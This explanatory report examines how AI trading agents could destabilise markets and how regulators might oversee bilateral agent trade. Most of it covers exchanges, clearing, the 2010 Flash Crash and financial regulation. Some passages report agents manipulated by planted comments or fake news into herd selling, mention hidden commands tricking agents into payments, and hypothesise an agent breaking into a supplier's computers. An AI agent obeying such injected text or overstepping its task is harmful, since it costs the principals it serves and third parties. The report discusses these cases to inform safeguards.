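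Traders can't always switch to another exchange when one fails. On July 8, 2015, a technical fault after a software update stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for more than three and a half hours. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares, so investors could send their orders there. In late November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago stopped futures trading on CME's electronic platform for more than ten hours. Most trade in CME's contracts on shares, government bonds, oil and gold had to wait.

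Clearing explains the difference. An investor who buys a share on one American exchange can sell it on another because the exchanges share a clearing house, but a trader who holds a CME future normally has to close it at CME. An exchange for computing time that holds both sides' stakes, as SF Compute does, would probably resemble CME, because neither side could easily move its stake elsewhere during an outage.

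When agents bargain in pairs, no single venue's failure can stop all trade, but the agents may still share a supplier. If a popular AI model went offline, every agent built on it would stop, wherever it traded. If a payment network failed, agents with no other way to pay would stop trading too.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case of a sudden collective collapse began on a single exchange. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and it trades only at CME. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the timeline from the regulators' joint report:

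| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day, and CME's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
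| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. It therefore sold faster when trading got busier, even though the price was falling.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell all day and hold very little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level records of every E-mini trade, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 had made up about a third of trading volume on the three previous days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They bought as the price began to fall, then sold about 2,000 contracts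 shortly before the pause, while the price dropped further.

High-frequency traders responded to price changes in statistically the same way during the crash as on the days before. They therefore didn't start the crash, and they had never been willing to hold enough to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Aldridge reads the evidence as showing that they amplified the fall. An exchange can look very liquid because fast traders pass the same contracts around, yet have few buyers who will keep what they buy.

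A central exchange didn't prevent the crash, but CME could stop all E-mini trading at once, and the price began to recover within moments of the pause. Shares, which trade on many venues, fared worse that afternoon. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers "suggestive evidence" that traders who normally buy on one market and sell on another stopped doing so. A large seller on one venue then had to rely on the buyers there. *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) also finds that the degree of fragmentation helps explain the most extreme price moves.

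Both studies compare public venues with each other, so they offer little evidence about bargaining in pairs. A market of private deals has no public price whose fall can trigger automatic sales within seconds, so a panic would probably spread more slowly. It would also be harder to notice and stop. If sellers' agents all read the same false report of a chip glut and cut their prices, each buyer would see only a few unusually low prices, and nobody could halt trading across the market.

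### Halts and price bands

CME's pause was a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. CME's system pauses trading when it detects that a chain would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no orders execute. Trading then restarts with an auction, so a continuous exchange briefly becomes a call market.

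In June 2010 the SEC and Finra, the brokerage industry's regulator, began a trial of trading pauses for individual shares. A trial of new rules for cancelling trades followed in September, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. American exchanges later replaced those pauses with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents a large company's share price from moving more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

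A call market that cleared agents' orders every few minutes would have such pauses built in. Buyers would have time to arrive before a burst of selling set the price, but prices couldn't respond to news between auctions. Aldridge describes evidence from Taiwan, where the stock exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Liquidity and price accuracy improved for small and medium-sized companies, while accuracy improved little for the largest. The drawbacks of regular auctions may therefore be greatest in thin markets, such as a market for an unusual type of chip.

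### Many agents on a few models

A trading pause helps if it gives traders time to disagree. But if a thousand agents run on three or four AI models, they might all reach the same conclusion again during the pause.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not help. They divide each agent's orders into a part that pushes the price toward the good's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is:

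variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same.

Ross and colleagues estimated these quantities by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance for one model was 0.021, of which 0.010 never cancels. The formula gives a variance of about 0.011 for ten agents and about 0.010 for a thousand. If the agents were independent, the variances would be about 0.002 and 0.00002.

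Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Buying agents from several AI companies might therefore do less to prevent agents from rushing into the same trades than regulators would hope. But the evidence is thin because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. The scenarios also included analysts' opinions, and two capable models may agree simply because both interpreted those opinions correctly.

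Agreement can even make a market steadier. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value as more AI traders replaced random ones. The result reversed when every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large with only AI traders as with only random traders. This is a severe test, since the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

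Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, looked for the number of agents at which shared reactions cause a crash. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares in various situations. Given an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

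They then simulated an hour of trading in one share, with agents that made a decision every four minutes and sold as often as the models had. The fake report caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The table shows the largest price drop, averaged across runs, with 400 agents all using the same model.

| Shock | No AI agents | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
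|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Large sale over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sudden sale that causes a crash the size of 2010's | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The models behaved alike after the fake report but differently when only the price fell, because Luna didn't trade on price changes. They also responded differently to a real hoax from 2013, a false message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna usually held, and its stated reason was that the news needed confirmation. A mixture of models might therefore reduce the effect of some shocks, although Wang and Saxena didn't test a mixture.

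Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading after the fake report in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. Two simpler controls worked much better. One froze agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall. The other barred an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of its position's value. With both in place, the fake report lowered the price by only 1.1%, and the agents no longer deepened the 2010-sized crash.

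A small change made the second control dangerous. When agents had to sell at a 3% loss instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Faster models didn't help either. DeepSeek agents that decided every minute deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%.

These controls need only prices and positions, which a broker or an exchange can see without knowing what an agent has read. In bilateral trade, each principal would have to set its own limits, and there would be no common price to trigger a freeze. The freeze also halts trading when the market is calm. In a calm hour, it stopped trading among 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and among 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

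Wang and Saxena's market represents a thinly traded share in which every agent has the same holding and decides on the same schedule, whereas real agents would vary more. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in Federal Reserve experiments, AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. The survey found no study that measures herding in agents' live trading, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) finds no studies of agents' effect on markets at scale. A crash among agents that share models is plausible, but nobody yet knows how large or how likely it would be.

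### Which purchases carry a risk of default

*Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014) describes counterparty risk as the risk that the other side won't fulfil its future obligations. A spot purchase carries almost none, because the buyer pays and receives the good at once. An agent that pays 5 cents for a data file can lose 5 cents. The agent that buys 1,000 GPU-hours in advance, for use over 25 hours, can lose at most about $2,178, and its risk shrinks every hour.

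Long contracts are different because prices can change a lot before the contracts end. Suppose a company had reserved a node of eight H100 chips for a year at October 2025's price of $1.70 per GPU-hour, paying month by month, and the seller went bankrupt the following March, when the price had reached $2.35. With seven months left, or about 40,900 GPU-hours, replacing the node at the new price would cost about $26,600 extra, which is the company's exposure to the seller.

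If the company had promised some of those hours to customers, it might fail to deliver them, and the default could spread. Credit has a similar effect. A cloud provider that lets a hundred agents pay at the end of the month might be unable to pay its own electricity bill if the largest of them defaults. A clearing house can stop defaults from spreading because it pays what a failed trader owes. Exchanges that handle only prepaid spot trades have much less need for a clearing house.

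### When a clearing house reduces exposure

Even for long contracts, adding a clearing house can increase the amount traders stand to lose, because it can reduce netting, in which debts between the same two traders cancel.

For example, suppose a chip company owes a data center $5 million on contracts for computing time, and the data center owes the chip company $3 million on electricity contracts. If the chip company fails, the data center loses only the $2 million difference. If a clearing house takes over the computing contracts, it owes the data center the $5 million, but the data center still owes the chip company $3 million, so the two debts no longer cancel. However, the data center may owe other traders money on computing contracts, and the clearing house can set those debts against the $5 million.

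A clearing house for one class of contract therefore adds netting across traders but removes some netting across classes. Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out which effect is larger. Their model has N traders and K classes of contract, and every pair of traders has a position in every class. The future values of these positions are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

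A trader is exposed only when the other side owes it money. For a normal position with standard deviation s, the average exposure is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Independent positions add up by their variances, so K positions with one partner have a combined standard deviation of σ√K. Without a clearing house, a trader's average exposure to its N − 1 partners is:

(N − 1) × σ√K / √(2π)

If a clearing house takes one class, each pair nets the other K − 1 classes. The trader also has one position with the clearing house, which combines what were N − 1 separate positions. Its average exposure becomes:

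[(N − 1) × σ√(K − 1) + σ√(N − 1)] / √(2π)

The clearing house lowers exposure if the second expression is smaller than the first. Cancelling the common factors and dividing by N − 1 leaves:

√K − √(K − 1) > 1/√(N − 1)

Write a for the left-hand side. Because a multiplied by √K + √(K − 1) equals 1, it follows that 2√K = a + 1/a. This sum falls as a rises toward 1, so the condition is the same as 2√K < 1/√(N − 1) + √(N − 1). The right-hand side equals N/√(N − 1), and squaring gives Duffie and Zhu's result:

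K < N² / (4(N − 1))

With 12 traders, the limit is 144/44, or about 3.3 classes. The table gives each trader's average exposure when σ is $1 million.

| Classes of contract | No clearing house | Clearing house for one class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.39 million | $1.32 million | −70% |
| 2 | $6.21 million | $5.71 million | −8% |
| 3 | $7.60 million | $7.53 million | −1% |
| 4 | $8.78 million | $8.92 million | +2% |
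| 10 | $13.88 million | $14.49 million | +4% |

The increases and most of the reductions are small. Average exposure would fall much more, from $8.78 million to $2.65 million, if a single clearing house took all four classes. Duffie and Zhu also show that clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always leaves more exposure than clearing them together. With 12 traders and two classes, average exposure would be $2.65 million with two clearing houses and $1.87 million with one. If CME and Nodal Exchange both launch GPU futures and each clears its own contracts, traders who use both would lose some netting.

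The exact limit depends on assumptions that would often be false in a market for computing time. AI companies mostly buy, so they have few opposite positions for a clearing house to cancel. Some types of contract would be much larger than others, and clearing the largest one would help more than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out collateral, which traders deposit to cover possible losses.

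Not every pair of traders would deal with each other, either. Garratt and Zimmerman extend the model to networks in which a few dealers handle much of the trade. When a small number of dealers trade many classes, clearing one class centrally raises both the average exposure and its variability. In other cases, it raises the average but reduces the variability, a trade-off that cautious traders might accept.

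An average also doesn't show which traders would lose money at the same time. If 12 traders each have exposure to the other 11, one trader's failure causes each of the others a limited loss, but if they all have exposure to one clearing house instead, its failure hits all 12 on the same day. Clearing can make defaults less likely to spread and still make the worst case larger, so the quality of the clearing house's own collateral and reserves matters a great deal.

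### Debts that other traders can't see

Duffie and Zhu take traders' positions as given, but Acharya and Bisin argue that the way a market is organized changes how much risk traders take on. In an OTC market, a buyer of insurance can't see how much insurance the seller has already sold to others, so the seller doesn't have to lower its price even though each further sale makes it less able to pay everyone.

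Their real-world example is the insurer A.I.G., which had sold many investors protection against losses on mortgage-backed products. In September 2008, investors learned that A.I.G. didn't have enough cash to back these promises. Each investor's protection lost much of its value because of A.I.G.'s contracts with others.

Acharya and Bisin also give a numerical example with a 10% chance of a downturn. Insurers will have $10 in a downturn, and their customers will have nothing. Each contract promises $1 if the downturn comes. An insurer that defaults pays out everything it has and also bears a bankruptcy cost for each contract it sold.

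| Bankruptcy cost per contract | Contracts sold | Price of a contract | Paid per $1 promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 11 | 30 cents | 91 cents |
| 1 cent | 548 | 0.67 cents | 2 cents |

Customers expect the default and pay less, so they end up equally well off in both rows. The waste is the bankruptcy costs, which come to about $5.50 either way. If bankruptcy cost an insurer more than about 55 cents per contract, the insurer would sell only as many contracts as it could pay out on, and nobody would bear these costs.

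Making positions visible fixes the problem in this example, because customers would then pay less for contracts from an insurer that had oversold. The insurer would gain nothing by selling more contracts than it could pay in full, since its total income would stop rising at that point. Acharya and Bisin therefore value central clearing mainly as a source of information. Their argument holds even where netting alone wouldn't justify a clearing house by Duffie and Zhu's formula.

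Agents could make overselling easier. A cloud company's agent might negotiate with forty buyers at once and promise next March's machine hours to more of them than the company can supply. Each buyer's agent would see only its own contract, which would look reasonable. An exchange that reserves the machines, as SF Compute does for its sellers, prevents overselling. A shared register of promised hours would also prevent it, even if buyers and sellers still agreed on prices in private. Acharya and Bisin discuss a similar design by Leitner, in which traders declare their deals and the system reveals only the traders who reach a set limit.

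A register of each seller's own promises isn't always enough, because a company that resells computing time depends on its suppliers, and on their suppliers, to deliver. Acharya and Bisin show that prices would then have to reflect the positions of the whole chain, which few companies would want to disclose. Requiring collateral and paying hidden contracts last in a bankruptcy both reduce overselling without ending it.

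### Keeping a crash among agents away from everyone else

If some failures are unavoidable, another approach is to limit how far they spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats the markets where agents deal with each other as a "sandbox economy" and classifies such economies in two ways. A sandbox is *intentional* if someone designed it, for instance to run safe experiments, or *emergent* if it arose because many people happened to adopt agents. It is also *permeable* or *impermeable*, depending on how freely money and shocks pass between it and the human economy.

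Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy unless someone intervenes. This is much like agents joining the existing economy, as Muse does when it pays a shop by card. In such an economy, a flash crash among agents could spread to people's savings and employers.

Giving agents their own currency, and having humans oversee its exchange for ordinary money, could insulate people from a crash. Suppose the manufacturer from earlier sections buys $10,000 of agent credits to pay for research and computing time. If a crash halves their value, the manufacturer loses $5,000, but the agents can't access its bank account. Using separate currencies for different communities or purposes could contain a crash further.

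Tomašev and colleagues also propose containing problems as quickly as agents can cause them. If an AI overseer flagged suspicious activity, automated adjudicators could temporarily freeze the account or transaction while they gathered evidence. Human experts would decide the hardest cases. Such freezes would be much easier to enforce at a few venues than across thousands of private deals.

Insulation has drawbacks, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". The owner of the research agent has to pay for electricity and staff in dollars. If the rules let owners convert only 5% of their original credits each day, the owner would wait 20 days to get all its money out, and would probably charge more for work paid in credits. Owners might also rush to convert while they could at the first sign of trouble, which could start the crash the limit was meant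 to contain.

A separate currency also doesn't prevent harm from the goods bought with it. If the manufacturer drops a sound supplier because of a bad report, people lose work regardless of which currency the manufacturer used to buy the report. Currency controls therefore work better for computing time that agents use for further digital work than for purchases that people depend on directly.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying these ideas in supervised pilots first, such as one in which agents manage the energy grid of a university campus. Extending the ideas to ordinary commerce would be harder, because no single company or government decides how permeable the agents' economy is. A seller that accepts only agent credits would lose customers to one that takes dollars. Agents already spend dollars and stablecoins, so the designers of an insulated market would have to persuade firms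 to give up a form of payment that works.

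## What authorities can do when trade is bilateral

When agents bargain in pairs, no exchange operator holds a log of their deals or can suspend an agent that breaks the rules. But governments have supervised markets of private deals by ordering dealers to report trades, moving some trading onto licensed venues, making traders prove who they are, and deciding who pays when a deal goes wrong.

### Reporting trades after they happen

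American corporate bonds trade over the counter, and before 2002 nobody published the prices of most trades. In the late 1990s the SEC asked the brokerage industry's self-regulator, now called Finra, to collect a report of every trade, build a database for regulators and set up a surveillance program to detect misconduct. Dealers began reporting to the new system, the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), in July 2002, and at first they had 75 minutes to report each trade.

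Regulators received reports on all the bonds from the start, but Finra published prices in stages. It began with large, safe issues and reached the riskiest and least traded bonds in February 2005. Economists could therefore compare bonds whose prices had just become public with bonds whose prices were still private. Customers kept trading through dealers, so the comparison shows how publishing prices alone affects a bilateral market.

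*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) found that institutions' trading costs fell by about 50% on bonds the system covered. Costs also fell by about 20% on bonds it didn't yet cover, perhaps because the price of one bond helps investors judge similar ones. Large dealers lost market share.

Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2004), in *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs*, used every trade that dealers reported in 2003 and found that publishing prices lowered customers' costs by at least 0.05 percent of the trade's value, or $15 on a typical $30,000 trade. Customers traded about $2 trillion that year in bonds without published prices, so extending publication to all bonds would save them at least $1 billion a year. The final version, *Corporate Bond Market Transaction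 Costs and Transparency* (2007), added another year of data and again found that costs dropped when publication began.

The least traded bonds are the main reason for doubt. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) covered all the stages and estimated that the cost of a round trip, in which a dealer buys a bond and soon sells it, fell by 18.5%. In the last group of bonds, which were mostly risky and thinly traded, the cost fell by 22.9% but the number of trades fell by 71.1%. Most of the missing trades were under $100,000, the small investors' trades that supporters of TRACE had expected to increase. This result fits dealers' warning that they would hold fewer of these bonds if their margins shrank.

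Regulators gained a nearly complete record of the market, with 8.7 million reports in 2003. The three studies measure trading costs, so they do not show how much misconduct the record helped uncover.

A similar rule could work well for computing time. If sellers had to report their prices, the $3.00 buyer from the earlier example could see that others had paid $2.10 that morning and refuse to pay $2.90. Agents would probably benefit sooner than bond investors did, since most small investors in 2003 couldn't even get the last price from their brokers, according to Edwards and colleagues.

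The rule would need someone to report trades. TRACE relies on licensed dealers, who take part in nearly every bond trade. Large cloud companies could report sales of computing time, but when a small firm's agent buys a research report from another small firm's agent, neither firm is an obvious choice to report the sale. Their payment company could report the amount, but it may not know what the buyer bought.

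To be comparable, prices also have to refer to the same thing. A bond is identical whoever sells it, but two contracts for GPU-hours may differ in network speed, start date and reliability. The next buyer would learn very little from a published price of $40 for the custom report on suppliers, though a regulator might still want to know who paid whom.

The number of trades could be very large. Coinbase counted more than 160 million agent payments on its network in June 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026). That is about 18 times the number of reports bond dealers filed in all of 2003. Such totals may overstate real demand. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a meeting the law firm sponsored in June, records doubts about whether incentives had inflated early x402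 volumes. Computers can file reports cheaply, but somebody has to build the connection, correct errors and answer the regulator's questions. Opponents of TRACE complained that these costs fell most heavily on small firms. A rule for agents could exempt sellers below a certain annual turnover, or purchases of a few cents unless one buyer makes thousands of them.

Reports can also expose private business. If the public learned that the manufacturer had bought a study of failing suppliers, its suppliers might panic. TRACE dealt with a milder version of this problem by hiding the exact size of large trades. It showed a $20 million trade in a risky bond only as more than $1 million, and for a while it delayed publication of some large trades by two or four business days. Authorities could keep the details of agents' deals confidential and publish only delayed averages. This would also make collusion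 harder, as it would on an exchange.

### Moving private trades onto venues

Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for one that moves with the market. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required firms to report swaps, send standard ones to clearing houses, and trade the most liquid ones on licensed electronic venues called "swap execution facilities". Each venue has to offer an order book, but customers can also ask several dealers for quotes. The trading requirement began to apply in February 2014.

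Benos, Payne and Vasios (2016), in *Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity*, compared dollar swaps, which moved to the venues in large numbers, with euro swaps, which mostly didn't. Measures of liquidity improved by 12% to 19% more for the dollar swaps, saving investors roughly $3 million to $6 million a day. Dealers faced more competition because active American customers began trading with more of them.

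But few customers used the order books. *Swap trading after Dodd-Frank* (Riggs, Onur and colleagues, 2020) examines index credit default swaps, which cover a group of borrowers. It uses every message from May 2016 on the two largest venues for these contracts, which together handled about 85% of the market. Customers did more than 60% of their business by responding to a single dealer's displayed quote. When they asked for competing quotes instead, they contacted only about four dealers on average, although more were available. Although the law had moved these trades onto venues, most were still deals between one customer and one dealer.

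Riggs and colleagues give two reasons. One is that customers prefer dealers they already know, especially those that handle their clearing. The other is the winner's curse. Suppose a company wants to sell 1,000 spare GPU-hours and asks ten resellers for a bid. The highest bid will probably come from the reseller with the fewest hours in stock. By winning, that reseller learns that the other nine probably have plenty, so it will struggle to sell the hours on to them. The more resellers the company asks, the harder the winner can expect resale to be, so each reseller bids more cautiously or doesn't reply.

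The swap data fit this explanation. Dealers answered about 90% of requests sent to three to five of them, and about 80% of requests sent to more than five. Riggs and colleagues also cite a study in which corporate bond customers typically asked 25 or more dealers and only 10% to 30% replied. At those rates, asking 25 bond dealers brings two to eight quotes, while asking four swap dealers brings three or four. The two markets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an AI agent that can contact sixty sellers for free may not get many more offers than one that contacts ten.

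The venues were useful for oversight even though their order books were empty. A public trade report contains little about how the trade came about. The venues' records let Riggs and colleagues, who included economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), follow each request from the customer's first message through the dealers' replies to the trade, if there was one. If agents had to negotiate on a licensed venue, each pair would still settle its own price, but an investigator could use the venue's records to see whether a seller's agent quoted higher prices to customers it believed were desperate. The venue could also refuse orders from a stolen account.

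The rule applied to any trade that involved a "US person", so some banks with desks in several countries avoided it by shifting their euro swaps with other dealers to desks outside the United States. Benos and colleagues found that trades between American and foreign dealers fell from 20% of the euro market's daily volume to 5%. The dealers probably wanted to keep control over whom they traded with, which is harder on an open venue. Dollar swaps didn't move in the same way, because American firms dominate that market.

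Agents can run on servers in any country, so a rule that depended on where the software runs would be easy to escape. The rule would have to depend on where the principal is instead. Even then, foreign principals would not be covered unless their own countries had similar rules. Clifford Chance's notes describe agent payments as "natively jurisdiction-blind" and all the rules under discussion as national.

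The longer record of Dodd-Frank's swap rules is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Has Dodd-Frank Improved or Impeded Swap Markets?* (2026) summarizes a study of American banking firms from 2000 to 2025. The firms' use of interest rate and credit default swaps, which Dodd-Frank affected most, declined substantially, while their use of currency and equity swaps, which were not subject to some of the rules, grew. But swaps became more popular for hedging relative to futures, options and forwards.

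A trading requirement also needs a standard product. Under the CFTC's procedure, a venue proposes that a swap is ready for mandatory trading, and the agency considers how much and how often the swap trades. An hour on a popular GPU might pass a similar test, but a custom research report never would. Congress would probably have to give an agency the power to impose the test, since the CFTC's authority over swaps doesn't extend to ordinary sales of computing time.

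### Proving who an agent acts for

A trade report is of limited use if nobody can connect the account it names to a person. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that governments had to invent legal identity for people and companies too. As early as the fourth century BCE, the Qin dynasty in China made people take surnames so that it could tax them. Today an American company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. Registration makes others more willing to sign contracts with the company because they could take it to court.

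Hadfield and Koh argue that agents need comparable institutions. Governments could require every agent that enters a contract to register under a person or company legally accountable for it. They could also license agents for work such as law or finance, much as they license people, or restrict some agents to approved platforms where others can monitor them.

A seller that receives an order needs to know which agent sent it, whom the agent acts for, and whether that person or firm authorized the purchase. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, argues that the card networks' registries mainly help with the first. They show that an agent has registered with a network, but they don't give the seller legally recognized proof of whom the agent acts for or what that person or firm approved.

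Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable discussed providing such proof with signed credentials, similar to the instructions users sign under Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The manufacturer could sign a statement that its agent may spend up to $50 per report until Friday, and the seller would check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The agent doesn't need its own legal identity, so the method works even for an agent that exists for only a few minutes. The technology is available, but few people use it yet.

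The seller still needs proof that the key belongs to the manufacturer. Birch thinks the European Union's eIDAS regulation, in force since 2016, could supply that proof for agents. It requires member states to recognize each other's national electronic identities for public services, and it creates a common legal framework for electronic signatures and for seals, the equivalent for companies. The system would work only as well as the checks on the companies behind the agents, because a valid signature from a shell company doesn't show who controls the company.

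The law on delegation is less developed. According to Clifford Chance's notes, no legally recognized framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent is itself a legal person. British payment law generally requires "strong customer authentication", such as a password plus a code on the customer's phone. The law firm Pinsent Masons says lawmakers designed this requirement for payments that people start themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes possible workarounds, such as letting a customer authenticate once when setting up the agent or put certain shops on a trusted list. It is uncertain whether a single approval would properly cover hundreds of purchases that the agent chooses over the following months.

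Some participants in the roundtable thought existing rules could apply more widely. Britain already licenses firms that start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. Instructing the bank to pay for a pair of headphones is a regulated activity, even though choosing them for the customer isn't. On this view, the company that operates a shopping agent needs a license or a licensed partner, and the agent is just a new way for the customer to give permission.

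A signed credential also doesn't make an agent safe. Hidden commands like those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could still trick it into sending money within its approved limits. According to the roundtable's notes, one such weakness could affect thousands of agents at once. Banks may find these payments hard to spot because their fraud systems look for behavior that seems automated, which includes every legitimate payment by an agent. Identity checks would help investigators find out whose agents paid and where the money went, but might not stop the payments.

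Registries can shut out newcomers. Participants in the roundtable expected shops, rather than shoppers, to decide which agents may buy, and most shops to require a certificate like the card industry's certificate for data security. A two-person firm might be unable to afford one, though a large AI company could easily pay for it. If shoppers then settled on a few trusted agents, switching would become harder and competition would weaken. One participant wanted lighter rules for small and early-stage firms. A public registry could help if it accepted every agent that met published standards and let rejected developers appeal.

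Keeping records for a long time creates a related problem. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Records help people avoid cheats, but they can also draw all the business to a few agents with long, favorable histories, and a better newcomer may never get its first customer. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which erasing some records improves outcomes. A registry might therefore delete records of minor violations after a year or two, though it would have to stop agents' owners from erasing or faking records themselves.

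### Who pays when a deal goes wrong

Under existing law, an AI agent that isn't a legal person can't own assets, sign a contract in its own name or owe damages. If a blockchain records a payment between two agents' wallets and neither wallet belongs to a person or company, the law doesn't recognize the payment. A court therefore has to find a person or company behind the agent.

Responsibility is often easy to assign. If a shop provides an agent to help customers on its own site, the shop is responsible for what the agent does. If a shopper gives an agent exact instructions, existing payment rules mostly settle who bears a loss. Cases are harder when the instructions are loose or the violation is small. The roundtable discussed a shopper who sets a limit of £200 and whose agent finds the right product for £202. A shop that could see the signed limit would at least know that it was taking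 a risk by accepting the order.

Hadfield and Koh explain why making the principal liable for everything an AI agent does would be a large legal change. When a human agent acts for someone, the principal is usually liable only for actions within the authority it gave, or appeared to give. An instruction like "go make $1 million" leaves the limits of that authority unclear. Few legal systems make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a user may have no reliable way to control what an AI agent does.

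Lawmakers could also make developers liable for what their models do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would do this for unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Suppose the manufacturer's agent, looking for evidence that a supplier is in trouble, breaks into the supplier's computers. The manufacturer never asked for a break-in, and the supplier has no contract with the manufacturer's AI company. Under the draft, the supplier could hold the developer responsible. Developers can do more than users to prevent such behavior, so liability is most likely to change how agents work if it falls on developers. The rule would be harder to apply to an open model that a stranger has modified.

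Companies can also divide the risk between themselves by contract, and the roundtable participants expected contracts to allocate much of the risk in business deals. But contracts can't override every other law. For example, the law firm Freshfields (2026) says that under data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data beyond its instructions may become primarily liable. Firms can also agree beforehand to take disputes to private arbitration instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association introduced a Legal Context Protocol in June 2026.

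According to the roundtable's notes, banks can bear the cost of fraudulent crypto transactions because regulators can reach banks more easily than the companies that build the technology. Banks could become liable for agents' transactions for the same reason. They would then be paying for failures they can't fix, and would have good reason to refuse agents' payments altogether.

Liability also fails when the responsible party can't cover the loss. Suppose the manufacturer pays $40 for a report, wrongly drops a sound supplier because of it, and loses $200,000. If the research agent's owner is a company with only $3,000, the manufacturer can recover at most $3,000 in court. The owner also has little reason to spend $10,000 on making the agent more accurate, because it can't lose more than the $3,000 it has.

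Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood, as the law has done for corporations. An agent would then have to hold assets that a court could seize. This would help victims only if the assets were large enough, and owners would have an incentive to keep them small. Lawmakers could set a minimum for these assets or require insurance. The roundtable considered insurance and deposits for high-value transactions, with lighter checks for small ones. A $10,000 deposit might deter careless sellers of research reports, but it would also keep out honest sellers who can't raise the money.

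### What regulators had done by the end of 2026

Britain's regulators have said the most about agents, mainly by explaining how existing rules apply. On March 9, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use agents (Lewis Silkin, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI*, 2026). The CMA expects people to review an agent's work regularly, including its prices and handling of refunds, and to correct problems quickly (Reed Smith, *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*). For now, it doesn't favor sweeping new rules (Bristows, *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*).

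Later that month the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint paper through the DRCF, *The Future of Agentic AI*. It presents regulation as a way to enable innovation while protecting consumers. One shopping assistant could raise concerns for all four regulators, so a small developer may have to understand four sets of rules before selling it.

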